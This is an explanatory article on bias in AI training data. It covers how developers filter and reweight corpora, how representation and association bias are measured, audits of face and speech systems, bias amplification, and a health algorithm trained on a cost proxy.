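# Bias in AI training data: what curation can fix and what it cannot

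## What a skew in training data is, and what curation means

Training data is the text, images, recordings and labels from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. A language model learns patterns from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. Most of the examples come from the public web, which over-represents some people, languages and opinions and nearly leaves others out, and models tend to reproduce this imbalance. In one English-German corpus, for instance, the masculine word for an engineer, "der Ingenieur", occurs 75 times as often as the feminine "die Ingenieurin". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to explain why translation software may choose the masculine word when the English text doesn't state the engineer's sex.

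People usually call this biased data, but the phrase covers several different faults, and fixing one can leave another unchanged. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a model, because developers choose what goes into it at almost every stage.

### From the web to an assistant

Developers begin by gathering text. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web and gives the copies away, put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 archive. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source. It also lists pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with ChatGPT users, examples written for training by experienced professionals, and synthetic data (text or images that another model generated). OpenAI does not disclose how much of the data comes from each source. The AI Accountability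 Lab in Dublin found in its assessment, *Claude Opus 5*, that Anthropic's equivalent document describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published a much fuller account for Olmo 3, its family of language models, and released the training data along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and applied a series of filters, which are word lists or classifiers used to decide which documents to drop before training. One filter blocked known spam and adult sites. Others dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language classifier dropped every page without English text. These filters left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion.

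Other teams follow much the same steps but use different criteria. *CuraWeb* (2026), a web dataset, also keeps only English. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps English and Chinese, and uses another model to screen out text that its developers' policies prohibit. A page in Swahili fails the language filter in all three projects. It is excluded because of a decision about which languages the model is for, which doesn't require anyone involved to have a view about Swahili. Teams also use filters to enforce ethical choices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats safety and ethical constraints as a normal part of selecting data, usually applied through simple rules.

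After filtering its web pages, the Olmo team weighted them. It sorted the pages into 24 topics, with 20 levels of quality within each topic, and decided how much to take from each of the 480 bins. To choose the mix of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested each one on benchmark questions, fitted a statistical model that predicted scores from mixes, and took the mix with the best predicted average. That mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. To judge quality, the team used a classifier trained with chat transcripts and question-and-answer text as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. The best pages in a topic could appear up to seven times in the final mix and the worst not at all. Computer code went from about 1.5% of the available text to 6.9% of the training mix.

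Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, starts only then. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights whenever the prediction is off. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. For the larger Olmo model, pretraining and the shorter stages that complete the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, so a team cannot casually repeat the run to test a different filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists expense, error and slow feedback as the main obstacles to experiments on pretraining data.

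Midtraining continues the same process on a smaller and better corpus. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the usual mix as good general text plus question-and-answer pairs, instructions, mathematics and code. Olmo's midtraining mix held 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. For one part of the mix, the team selected the academically relevant forums on Reddit and had a commercial model rewrite the threads as multiple-choice questions. The choice of forums helped determine the content of the data, and the choice of rewriting model did too, though less visibly.

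The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, this stage needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Developers train the model on example answers, then reward it for outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for outputs that pass an automatic check. Whoever selects and instructs the raters therefore influences what the model learns.

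### Skewed relative to what?

Each of these steps made the data less like the web. Whether that made the data more or less biased depends on the standard of comparison. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. They give the example of a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The data may be fine if the car will stay in Pittsburgh, but it is badly skewed for a car meant for the whole United States, because the car may learn local driving customs as if they held everywhere.

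A skew is a difference between the make-up of a training set and the make-up someone thinks it should have, which is called the target distribution. The target might be the world's population, one country's users, or equal shares for every group. A dataset has no skew until someone names a target. Varoquaux (2024) concludes in *When AIs must overcome the data* that there is no unbiased data, only data that is nearer to or further from the behaviour one wants.

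Training a system on an accurate sample of reality is also a choice of target, and sometimes a poor one. Real driving contains very few accidents, so developers of autonomous vehicles add simulated ones, deliberately distorting the sample because the rare cases matter most. Danks and London describe a similar choice for a system that allocates healthcare. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflects the distribution they want.

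People can also set targets without discussing them as targets. The Olmo team chose the mix that did best on a set of benchmarks, and when they swapped in benchmarks that favoured coding or mathematics, the best-scoring mix changed. Politics was one of the 24 topics, so its share of the training text was a by-product of optimising for benchmark scores.

Curation is the work of moving data towards a target, and a curator has five tools for it.

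- Collecting brings in material that was missing. Common Crawl launched a project in December 2024 that asks speakers of other languages to help correct its surplus of English.
- Removing is what filters do.
- Reweighting changes how often the model meets an example, by copying, by sampling or by giving the example more influence on the training. Varoquaux tells of early Covid-19 models that predicted hospital stays that were too short, since the only finished stays on record were those of mild cases. The standard correction gives more weight to the few patients with long illnesses.
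- Relabelling keeps the example and changes the answer attached to it.
- Writing synthetic data supplies examples that nobody has recorded. OpenAI uses it for languages and subjects where specialised data is scarce. Yang and colleagues describe a version that takes existing sentences and swaps the gendered words, so that "he" and "she" turn up in the same contexts.

### Two ways to measure a skew

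The tools differ in what they can change. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that match pictures with captions, distinguishes two quantities that are both commonly called "imbalance".

Representation bias concerns how much of each group there is. For every group *k*, take the share *p*ₖ of the data that shows the group and the target share πₖ, and report the largest gap:

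RB = maxₖ | πₖ − *p*ₖ |

Association bias concerns what appears together with each group. For every group *k* and every trait *r*, such as an occupation, compare how common the trait is inside the group and outside it, and again report the largest gap:

AB = maxₖ,ᵣ | P(trait *r*, given group *k*) − P(trait *r*, given not group *k*) |

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 captioned images, 800 of men and 200 of women, and that 160 of the men and 10 of the women are engineers. If the target is equal shares, representation bias is the men's share minus the target share, or 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Association bias is the difference between the share of men who are engineers (160/800 = 0.20) and the share of women who are (10/200 = 0.05), which is 0.15.

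Copying the images of women until each one appears four times gives the dataset 800 images of men and 800 of women, which reduces representation bias to zero. Association bias stays at 0.15, because the copying multiplies images of women engineers and of other women equally. Women engineers now appear in 40 of the 800 images of women, which is still 5%.

| | Images of men (engineers) | Images of women (engineers) | Representation bias | Association bias |
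|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 800 (160) | 200 (10) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Every image of a woman appears 4 times | 800 (160) | 800 (40) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Women engineers appear 16 times, other women about 3.4 times | 800 (160) | 800 (160) | 0 | 0 |

Unequal copying, in the last row, does remove both. Its drawback, which neither formula measures, is that all 160 images of women engineers are copies of the same ten photographs. A curator could instead discard all but 34 of the 160 images of male engineers, which lowers the men's rate to the women's 5%. Either method nearly eliminates association bias, but engineers are common in one dataset and rare in the other, a difference the association formula does not measure.

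The two definitions also treat targets differently. The first includes the target π as an explicit term, which anyone can set. If the target is 80% men and 20% women, the original data has a representation bias of zero and no images need to change. The second formula has the fixed target that a trait should be equally common in every group. An accurate photographic record of a country where more men than women are engineers will therefore always score above zero and count as biased.

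Both measures apply to a model's outputs as well as its training data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could trace each kind of bias from data to outputs in more than 150 trained models.

### Four faults under one name

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help solve any of them. In their example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the model's ratings don't change.

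Her problem was missing coverage, meaning that the data had too few examples of a group for the model to learn it well. ImageNet, an image collection that has long been a standard in computer vision, had the same problem on a larger scale. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America. Even a sample that matches the population exactly can have this problem. Suresh and Guttag note that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of such a sample, which may not be enough to learn from.

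Unwanted associations are a different problem, because the group may be well represented. German text often mentions women but seldom refers to them with the word for engineer. A corpus ten times larger from the same sources would presumably do so at about the same rate, so collecting more text helps only if the new text differs from the old.

The co-worker wanted to predict who was qualified, but his labels were people's ratings, which are a proxy, or stand-in, for qualification. If the raters undervalued women, every new record repeated that bias. Suresh and Guttag give other examples of proxies, such as arrests for crimes, or the painkillers a doctor prescribes for the patient's pain. With more data of the same kind, the model estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. Fixing this means relabeling the data or predicting something else, which requires a better record of qualification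 or pain than the proxy, and often no such record exists.

Some skews are value-laden, meaning that people disagree about whether anything is wrong. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" could show 5% women, half, or some figure in between. Even perfect sampling and labels would not settle which is right, because the dispute is over the target distribution itself.

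A single dataset can have all four problems. For example, ten photographs of women engineers among many more of men are too few for a model to learn from, and the imbalance makes engineering look like men's work. The captions may also be wrong, and people may disagree about how many photographs of women engineers the dataset should include.

Researchers and critics disagree about how much of the harm each of these faults causes, and so about what curation can achieve. Some argue that bias is in the data and that better data will fix it. Others argue that models and the targets developers train them on create bias of their own, which remains even when the data changes. Still others argue that some skews reflect disagreements about values, and that a curator who corrects one takes a side.

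## The view that bias is in the data and better data fixes it

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a new tool for sharpening blurred faces, and got back a white man's face. When other people tried famous faces, the tool gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and turned Muhammad Ali white, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

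The online magazine The Gradient collected the argument that followed. LeCun clarified that bias can also come from four other sources: the design of a model's features, its architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. But he argued that data is the primary source because modern networks learn their features from raw input, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. His preferred remedy was to "equalize the frequencies of categories of samples during training". Stinson (2022) disputes the view in *Fuck the Algorithm* but describes it as popular among AI researchers.

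LeCun had a good case for PULSE itself. Sachit Menon, Alexandru Damian and colleagues built the tool and described it in *PULSE* (2020). A 16-by-16-pixel picture could have come from many different faces, and PULSE doesn't recover the real one. It searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. StyleGAN was trained on photographs from Flickr.

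After the Obama picture spread, the team looked for the cause. Searching a different region of StyleGAN's possible faces made no difference, nor did restarting the search from many random points. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of the photographs of Black people and 83.4% of those of white people, but the team judged such differences too small to be the main reason. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. Other researchers had found that 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black, so a search through them would mostly turn up white people.

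In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to LeCun's Senegal experiment. They trained five sharpening methods twice, once on FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial categories, and once on a subset that was more than 80% white. They then shrank 1,400 test photographs, 200 from each category, and had every method restore them. A classifier checked whether each restored face still fell in its original category. With balanced data, one method's error rate fell from 68% to 36% and another's from 56% to 37%, but PULSE's fell only from 65% to 59%.

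The training data did affect the outputs. When the team gave PULSE images so blurred that almost no information remained, the version trained on mostly white faces produced almost only white faces, while the version trained on balanced data produced Southeast Asian and Latino faces and no white ones. Equal data had not led to equal output, and no method passed the team's statistical tests of fairness. Part of the improvement from the balanced data may also come from its quantity, since the balanced set was about four times as large as the skewed one. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of data. A method designed for fairness got 33% of faces wrong after training on the skewed set, slightly better than the 36% for the method that improved most with balanced data.

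### The audits of face-analysis software

Commercial products provide stronger evidence that developers can close a gap. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The usual test collections contained mostly light-skinned people, so a service could score very well on them even if it failed for almost everyone with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, while no service's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

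In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the August 2018 versions of the services. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No service had started above 34.7%, so the one with the largest drop must have ended at about 4% or lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

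The fault is not an unavoidable feature of face analysis, since three companies reduced it this much in seven months. The second audit cannot show which changes produced the gain, because the companies made them in private. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft reported changing both its training data and its testing practices. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. The commentary adds that the study does not prove the first audit prompted the improvements. Amazon and Kairos make a weak comparison group, since the auditors had no earlier figures for either. Both audits also used the same portraits, so a company could have tuned its service to them.

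It is not clear what caused the services' errors. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated this at IBM in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, using a close copy of the parliamentary collection. In August 2018 IBM's own service misclassified the gender of 17.5% of the dark-skinned women and less than 2% of every other group. The team digitally lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women and left the rest of each picture alone. If skin colour were the problem, this should have removed most of the errors. It corrected the classification of only five women with one recolouring method and nine with another.

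Hair length seemed a more likely explanation. IBM's service correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair, and short hair was much more common among the dark-skinned women than among the light-skinned ones. But the gap remained when the team used classifiers that took only the face as input, with the hair cropped out.

The rest of the evidence pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup, which a network could treat as a strong sign that a face was a woman's. This evidence is more tentative because the team could not look inside IBM's service and instead examined a simpler network it had trained on photographs of celebrities.

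The data is still part of the problem, because celebrity photographs are mostly of light-skinned people, and presumably few of the women in them go without makeup. But a better dataset would have to vary in makeup and hair length as well as skin colour. If a developer added thousands of photographs of dark-skinned actresses in full makeup, the data would be balanced by skin colour, but the model might still misclassify a member of parliament with short hair and no makeup.

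### Where the gaps stand in 2025 and 2026

Vision models still work better for some people than for others. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, measured this with FHIBE, a test collection that Sony AI built from 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people in 81 countries and areas. They ran widely used models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups that the models handled best, while those who were older, dark-skinned or of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups handled worst.

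There were plenty of exceptions. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, and another did worst on a group of men of European ancestry. The images also have detailed labels for hair, pose, lighting and other features, so the team could look for causes. For example, face-matching models were less accurate for women, which the team traced to greater variation in the women's hairstyles. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model robust to changes of hairstyle, whereas a developer who knew only the error rates would probably collect more photographs of women.

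A speech system can transcribe people's words incorrectly, or it can transcribe them correctly and judge the speaker unfairly. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reported that the leading speech-to-text systems make many more mistakes for Black speakers than for white speakers. Employers use such systems to transcribe and score job interviews, schools use them for reading tests, and doctors use them to take notes, so a transcription error can end up in a grade or a medical record. One would expect such errors if the training data included too little speech from Black speakers.

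*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a study led by the University of Washington, found that AI models judged speakers unfairly by accent. 何 (2026) describes the results in *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分*, a Taiwanese news report from November. The researchers had four models, including two Gemini 2.5 models that Google released in 2025, score job interviews, presentations and language tests on a seven-point scale. The speakers had American, British, Indian, Chinese or Nigerian accents. American and British accents consistently scored highest, and Chinese and Nigerian accents scored lowest. The models' comments often described the Chinese and Nigerian speakers as unclear or hard to understand, even though the models had transcribed their words accurately.

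The researchers suspect that the training data either includes too few kinds of speakers or contains stereotyped descriptions of accents. These problems need different fixes. More recordings of Nigerian English would help a model that couldn't understand it, but these models understood it. If the data links a Nigerian accent with poor speaking, a developer would need to add recordings of Nigerian speakers with fair scores or remove the descriptions. Yulia Tsvetkov, who led the study, recommends more representative training data and separate test results for each group and dialect.

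Other tests have found smaller effects. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), one speech model's answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness than its answers to speakers with a southern British accent. But when the researchers had a judge model pick the best and worst answers, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine audio models were relatively robust to demographic factors but highly sensitive to the language of the question. An accent can affect a model's score for an interview much more easily than its answer to a question, which may explain some of the difference in results.

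The output of text models also seems to depend on how much of each kind of text they were trained on. AIhub's *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote to ChatGPT in several varieties of English. Its answers kept to standard American English far more than to any other variety, and it almost always used American spelling even when the message used British spelling. It sometimes imitated the writer's variety, more often for Nigerian and Indian English, which have many speakers, than for Jamaican English, which has fewer. The researchers took this as a sign that the make-up of the training data was responsible. This evidence is indirect, because they compared varieties within one model rather than retraining it on a different mix of data.

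Data is scarcer for smaller languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of seven Common Crawl archives for pages with Creative Commons licences in eight languages. The search found 87.5 billion tokens of English, 2.8 billion of Dutch and 0.2 billion of Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

LeCun's remedy of equalising the categories needs no new data. Suppose a training set has 980 examples of group A and 20 of group B, and the target is equal shares. The curator gives each example an importance weight, which is its group's target share divided by its actual share:

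- group A: 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51
- group B: 0.50 / 0.02 = 25

During training, the model's error on each example counts in proportion to this weight. The 980 examples of A now count as 500, as do the 20 examples of B, so both groups have the same influence on what the model learns. Repeating each example of B so that it appears 49 times would have the same effect on average.

The drawback is that half of the model's training signal now comes from 20 examples. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which they calculate from the weights *w*:

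*n*_eff = (sum of all *w*)² / (sum of all *w*²)

The weights sum to 1,000, which squared is 1,000,000. The squared weights sum to 980 × 0.51² + 20 × 25², or about 12,755. Dividing the first result by the second gives about 78, so an average over the 1,000 weighted examples is about as reliable as a plain average over 78 examples, provided that the examples are independent and vary about equally in the two groups.

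The weights do not improve anything within group B. Its photographs all have the same weight, so the formula applied to them alone still gives 20, the original number. The weights also magnify mistakes, because one mislabeled photograph in group B now has as much influence as 49 photographs in group A.

Adding more of group A hardly helps either. With a million examples of A and the same 20 of B, the effective sample size at equal shares is still only about 80. Eighty more examples of B would do far more:

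| Examples of A | Examples of B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20 | 0.51 | 25 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.50 | 25,000 | 80 |
| 980 | 100 | 0.55 | 5.4 | 363 |
| 980 | 500 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 1,324 |

These figures are averages, and a neural network can do somewhat better than they suggest because it can learn the features that groups share from any group's examples. It can learn what an eye looks like from anyone's photograph, but it still has to learn whatever is particular to group B from the 20 examples.

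If group B has no examples, its actual share is zero, and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. This happens to Swahili text when a language filter drops every page of it. The developer can relax the filter if Swahili pages exist, and otherwise has to collect some. Related material can sometimes fill part of the gap. Van Oort and colleagues added German and Danish text to their Dutch corpus because earlier research had found that moderate amounts of other languages improve a model's performance in a language with little data, especially when the grammars are similar.

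### Cost, consent and privacy

Collecting pictures of people properly is expensive. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318 of them for the first release of FHIBE. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 for each image kept, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it over two to three years. Some of the money went to paying contributors well, with the median person who supplied photographs earning 12 times the local minimum wage.

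FHIBE is a test collection, and training a model takes far more pictures. ImageNet has about 14 million. Collecting that many at $10.75 each would cost about $150 million, not counting the cost of checking them. Xiang and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to collect data ethically at the scale that training requires.

Copying pictures from the web costs much less, but it can bring lawsuits, and developers who are trying to correct a skew may be the most exposed to them. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes what happened to Diversity in Faces, a collection IBM released in 2018 so that researchers could check their models for bias. IBM had selected permissively licensed photographs of a diverse set of faces from Flickr and labelled their features. Plaintiffs sued IBM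 under an Illinois law that requires informed consent for processing biometric information, and they sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. IBM withdrew it. Other collections of Flickr photographs that were not assembled to improve fairness stayed online without any lawsuits.

Checking for balance makes the conflict with privacy worse, because a curator can't count groups without knowing who belongs to them. People may not want to disclose their ethnicity to a company, and countries don't agree on the categories, with some refusing to record race. Sony AI asked for pronouns, which it considered less sensitive than gender identity, and ancestry, which it considered more stable across countries than race. It also collected information about disability and pregnancy but published only totals, so outside researchers can't use FHIBE to test whether a model works worse for disabled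 people.

People in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has promised to replace their pictures as far as possible. That is manageable for a test collection, but deleting a photograph from training data does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

Consent also affects what a dataset contains. People who photograph themselves for one tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. On many tasks, models scored better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web. A dataset collected with consent can include people from everywhere and still lack the awkward angles and partly hidden bodies that cause many errors.

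The Dutch corpus shows the same effect in text. Van Oort and colleagues gathered 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, using only material whose owners had allowed it or whose copyright had expired. They left out Wikipedia because its licence might oblige a developer to release any model trained on it under the same terms. They included documents from Dutch archives, all at least 100 years old. The corpus therefore adds more Dutch text, but some of it was written by people who died long ago and reflects whatever views they held about women or the colonies.

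Developers can avoid some of these problems by generating synthetic people, who have no privacy to protect. According to *Mirror, Mirror*, the diversity of the data then depends on what the people specifying it think to ask for. A developer can ask for every skin tone and face shape and still get people who all have similar bodies and clothes and live in middle-class American homes.

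## The view that models and targets create bias of their own

A developer who has balanced a dataset still has to decide how large the model will be, how long to train it and what to reward. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker (2021), then a researcher at Google Brain, argues that these decisions help determine which groups a model works well for, even when the data stays the same.

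She starts from the limits of balancing. To reweight a dataset, a curator must know in advance which features cause the trouble and have labels for them and all their proxies, which is seldom possible with millions of pictures or pages of text. Some skew will remain, so the harm also depends on how the model treats it.

Most datasets have a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. Training usually minimises the average error, and rare cases contribute little to that average. Hooker compares a model to a house built from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

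Suppose group A supplies 98% of the training examples and group B 2%, and a developer has to shrink the model to fit on a phone. One method of shrinking it raises A's error rate by 1 percentage point, while another raises B's by 20 points.

- The first raises the average error by 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 points.
- The second raises it by 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 points.

A developer who looks only at average accuracy will choose the second. If both groups counted equally, the increases would be 0.5 and 10 points, and the first would be the better choice.

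Hooker cites experiments she ran with colleagues that found this pattern in compressed models. Developers compress models by pruning, which deletes some of the weights, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Both methods disproportionately reduced accuracy on rare groups, while accuracy on the most common features held up.

Privacy protection has a similar effect. Models can memorise their training data, and Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* notes that people have extracted credit card numbers from language models. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding random noise during training. Patterns with only a few examples can disappear in that noise, while common ones survive because thousands of examples repeat them. In one experiment that Hooker cites, differential privacy reduced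 accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

The length of training also matters. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult features late, so these are the first to be lost when a developer stops early to save time or avoid overfitting. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) supports the general point with a mathematical model in which standard training can favour the majority and neglect features that matter only for the minority.

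Hooker thinks a design choice is often easier to change than a dataset. Design choices can also help with auditing. If a developer compares a model before and after compression, people should first check the examples where the two versions' outputs differ, and finding these requires no group labels. She describes harm as a product of data and design together, but her essay gives no figures showing which matters more.

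### Why models exaggerate what they learn

A model can also enlarge a skew in its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using two image collections. In imSitu, each picture has labels for an activity and for who is doing it. COCO labels everyday objects, and the team took people's gender from the captions. They trained models to predict the activity or objects together with the gender, then compared men's share of each activity in the training data with their share in the predictions for new pictures.

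Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data and 16% in the predictions. Their share fell from 40% to 12% for serving and rose from 88% to 100% for tuning. On average, the share of the more common gender rose by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Where that gender already had more than 70% of the training examples, the average rise was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. But fewer than half of the activities and about two-thirds of the objects showed any increase.

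*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example of how this can happen without any error in the data. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always answers "nurse" is right 67% of the time. A model that answers "nurse" for a random two-thirds of the pictures preserves the original proportions, but it is right only 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). Rewarding accuracy therefore favors the model that raises the share of nurses from two-thirds to 100%. Real pictures usually contain some clues, so the exaggeration is smaller.

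Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the training data. They adjusted the model's predictions as a batch to keep men's share of each activity or object close to what it was in the training set. On test pictures, this cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training set. Even a perfect correction of this kind would only return the predictions to the skew in the training data.

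Amplification can build up if the outputs of one model become training data for the next. Taori and Hashimoto imagine users who let a model tag their photographs and then post them online, where the developer collects them to train a new version. In each round, people label *m* new pictures and the model labels *k*. If a newly trained model never differs from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, the total drift has a limit, however many rounds follow:

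drift ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If δ is 2 percentage points and there are equal numbers of human and model labels, the drift cannot exceed 4 points. The limit rises to 20 points when there are nine model labels for every human one. There is no limit when there are no human labels.

In their experiments, an image classifier stayed stable, but gender bias grew considerably on the imSitu dataset. With language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over the rounds, but much less when the models chose words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most probable text.

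The formula assumes that people keep taking the same kinds of pictures and that only the labels change. It does not cover a corpus such as Olmo 3's midtraining mix, where models wrote more than half of the text.

### Balanced labels and leaking pictures

An obvious remedy for models that exaggerate a skew is to train them on data without one. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried this with the same two image collections. They discarded pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with every label, which nearly eliminated association bias for the labelled objects and activities.

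The team measured what it called leakage to see whether the models still associated the labels with gender. It trained a separate classifier to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from the picture's labels alone, such as "plate" and "oven". The test used equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Any accuracy above that is dataset leakage, meaning that the labels reveal something about gender. To measure model leakage, the team used the trained model's outputs instead of the labels.

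A model also makes mistakes, and random mistakes blur the connection between labels and gender. The team therefore flipped some of the correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, and measured their leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference between the two at the same accuracy *a*:

Δ = λ_model(*a*) − λ_data(*a*)

| Training data | Pictures | Leakage from labels | Leakage from labels with random errors | Leakage from model | Amplification (points) |
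|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels predicted gender little better than chance. But the outputs of the model trained on balanced imSitu pictures still predicted it correctly three times out of four, and amplification was no lower than before.

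Wang and colleagues think the models were using unlabelled things in the pictures. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the model will then label too many women as cooking.

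The experiment probably overstates the amplification somewhat. The classifier that predicted gender received numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and scores can carry more information. Balancing did reduce model leakage on COCO by seven points, but it also left much less training data, which made the models less accurate.

The team had more success changing the training. It added a critic, a small network that tried to work out the person's gender from the main model's internal representation of the picture. The main model had to do its task while making the critic fail, which meant minimising

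task error − λ × critic's error

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. With the original data, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, at a cost of one to two points on a standard accuracy score. Blacking out people's faces reduced it only to 9.3 on COCO, so most of the cues were elsewhere in the picture. Amplification was lowest, at 2.5 and 4.6 points, when the team used the critic and the balanced data together, though accuracy suffered from the smaller datasets.

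### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Some models learn to predict the wrong thing, and the best-known case comes from American healthcare. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that scored patients' health risks. *Digital health promotion*, a review of online health programmes, explains that the algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs, partly because financial data is easier to get. Black patients in the United States have more trouble reaching and affording care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients the same risk score as healthier white patients.

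A simplified example shows why more data would not help. Suppose that patients with good access to care cost $1,000 a year for each chronic illness, patients with poor access cost $700, and a support programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,900. A patient with good access then qualifies with five illnesses, while one with poor access needs seven. Ten times as many records would only make the estimates of $1,000 and $700 more precise, and giving the two groups equal weight would not change them. Removing race from the records would probably do little, since a patient's past spending contains much of the same information.

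Predicting the number of illnesses instead solves the problem in this example. With a threshold of five, both groups qualify at the same level of need, and the developer can use the same patients and the same kind of model. In practice, a new label can also be flawed. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of diagnoses would still underestimate their needs, though probably by less than cost does.

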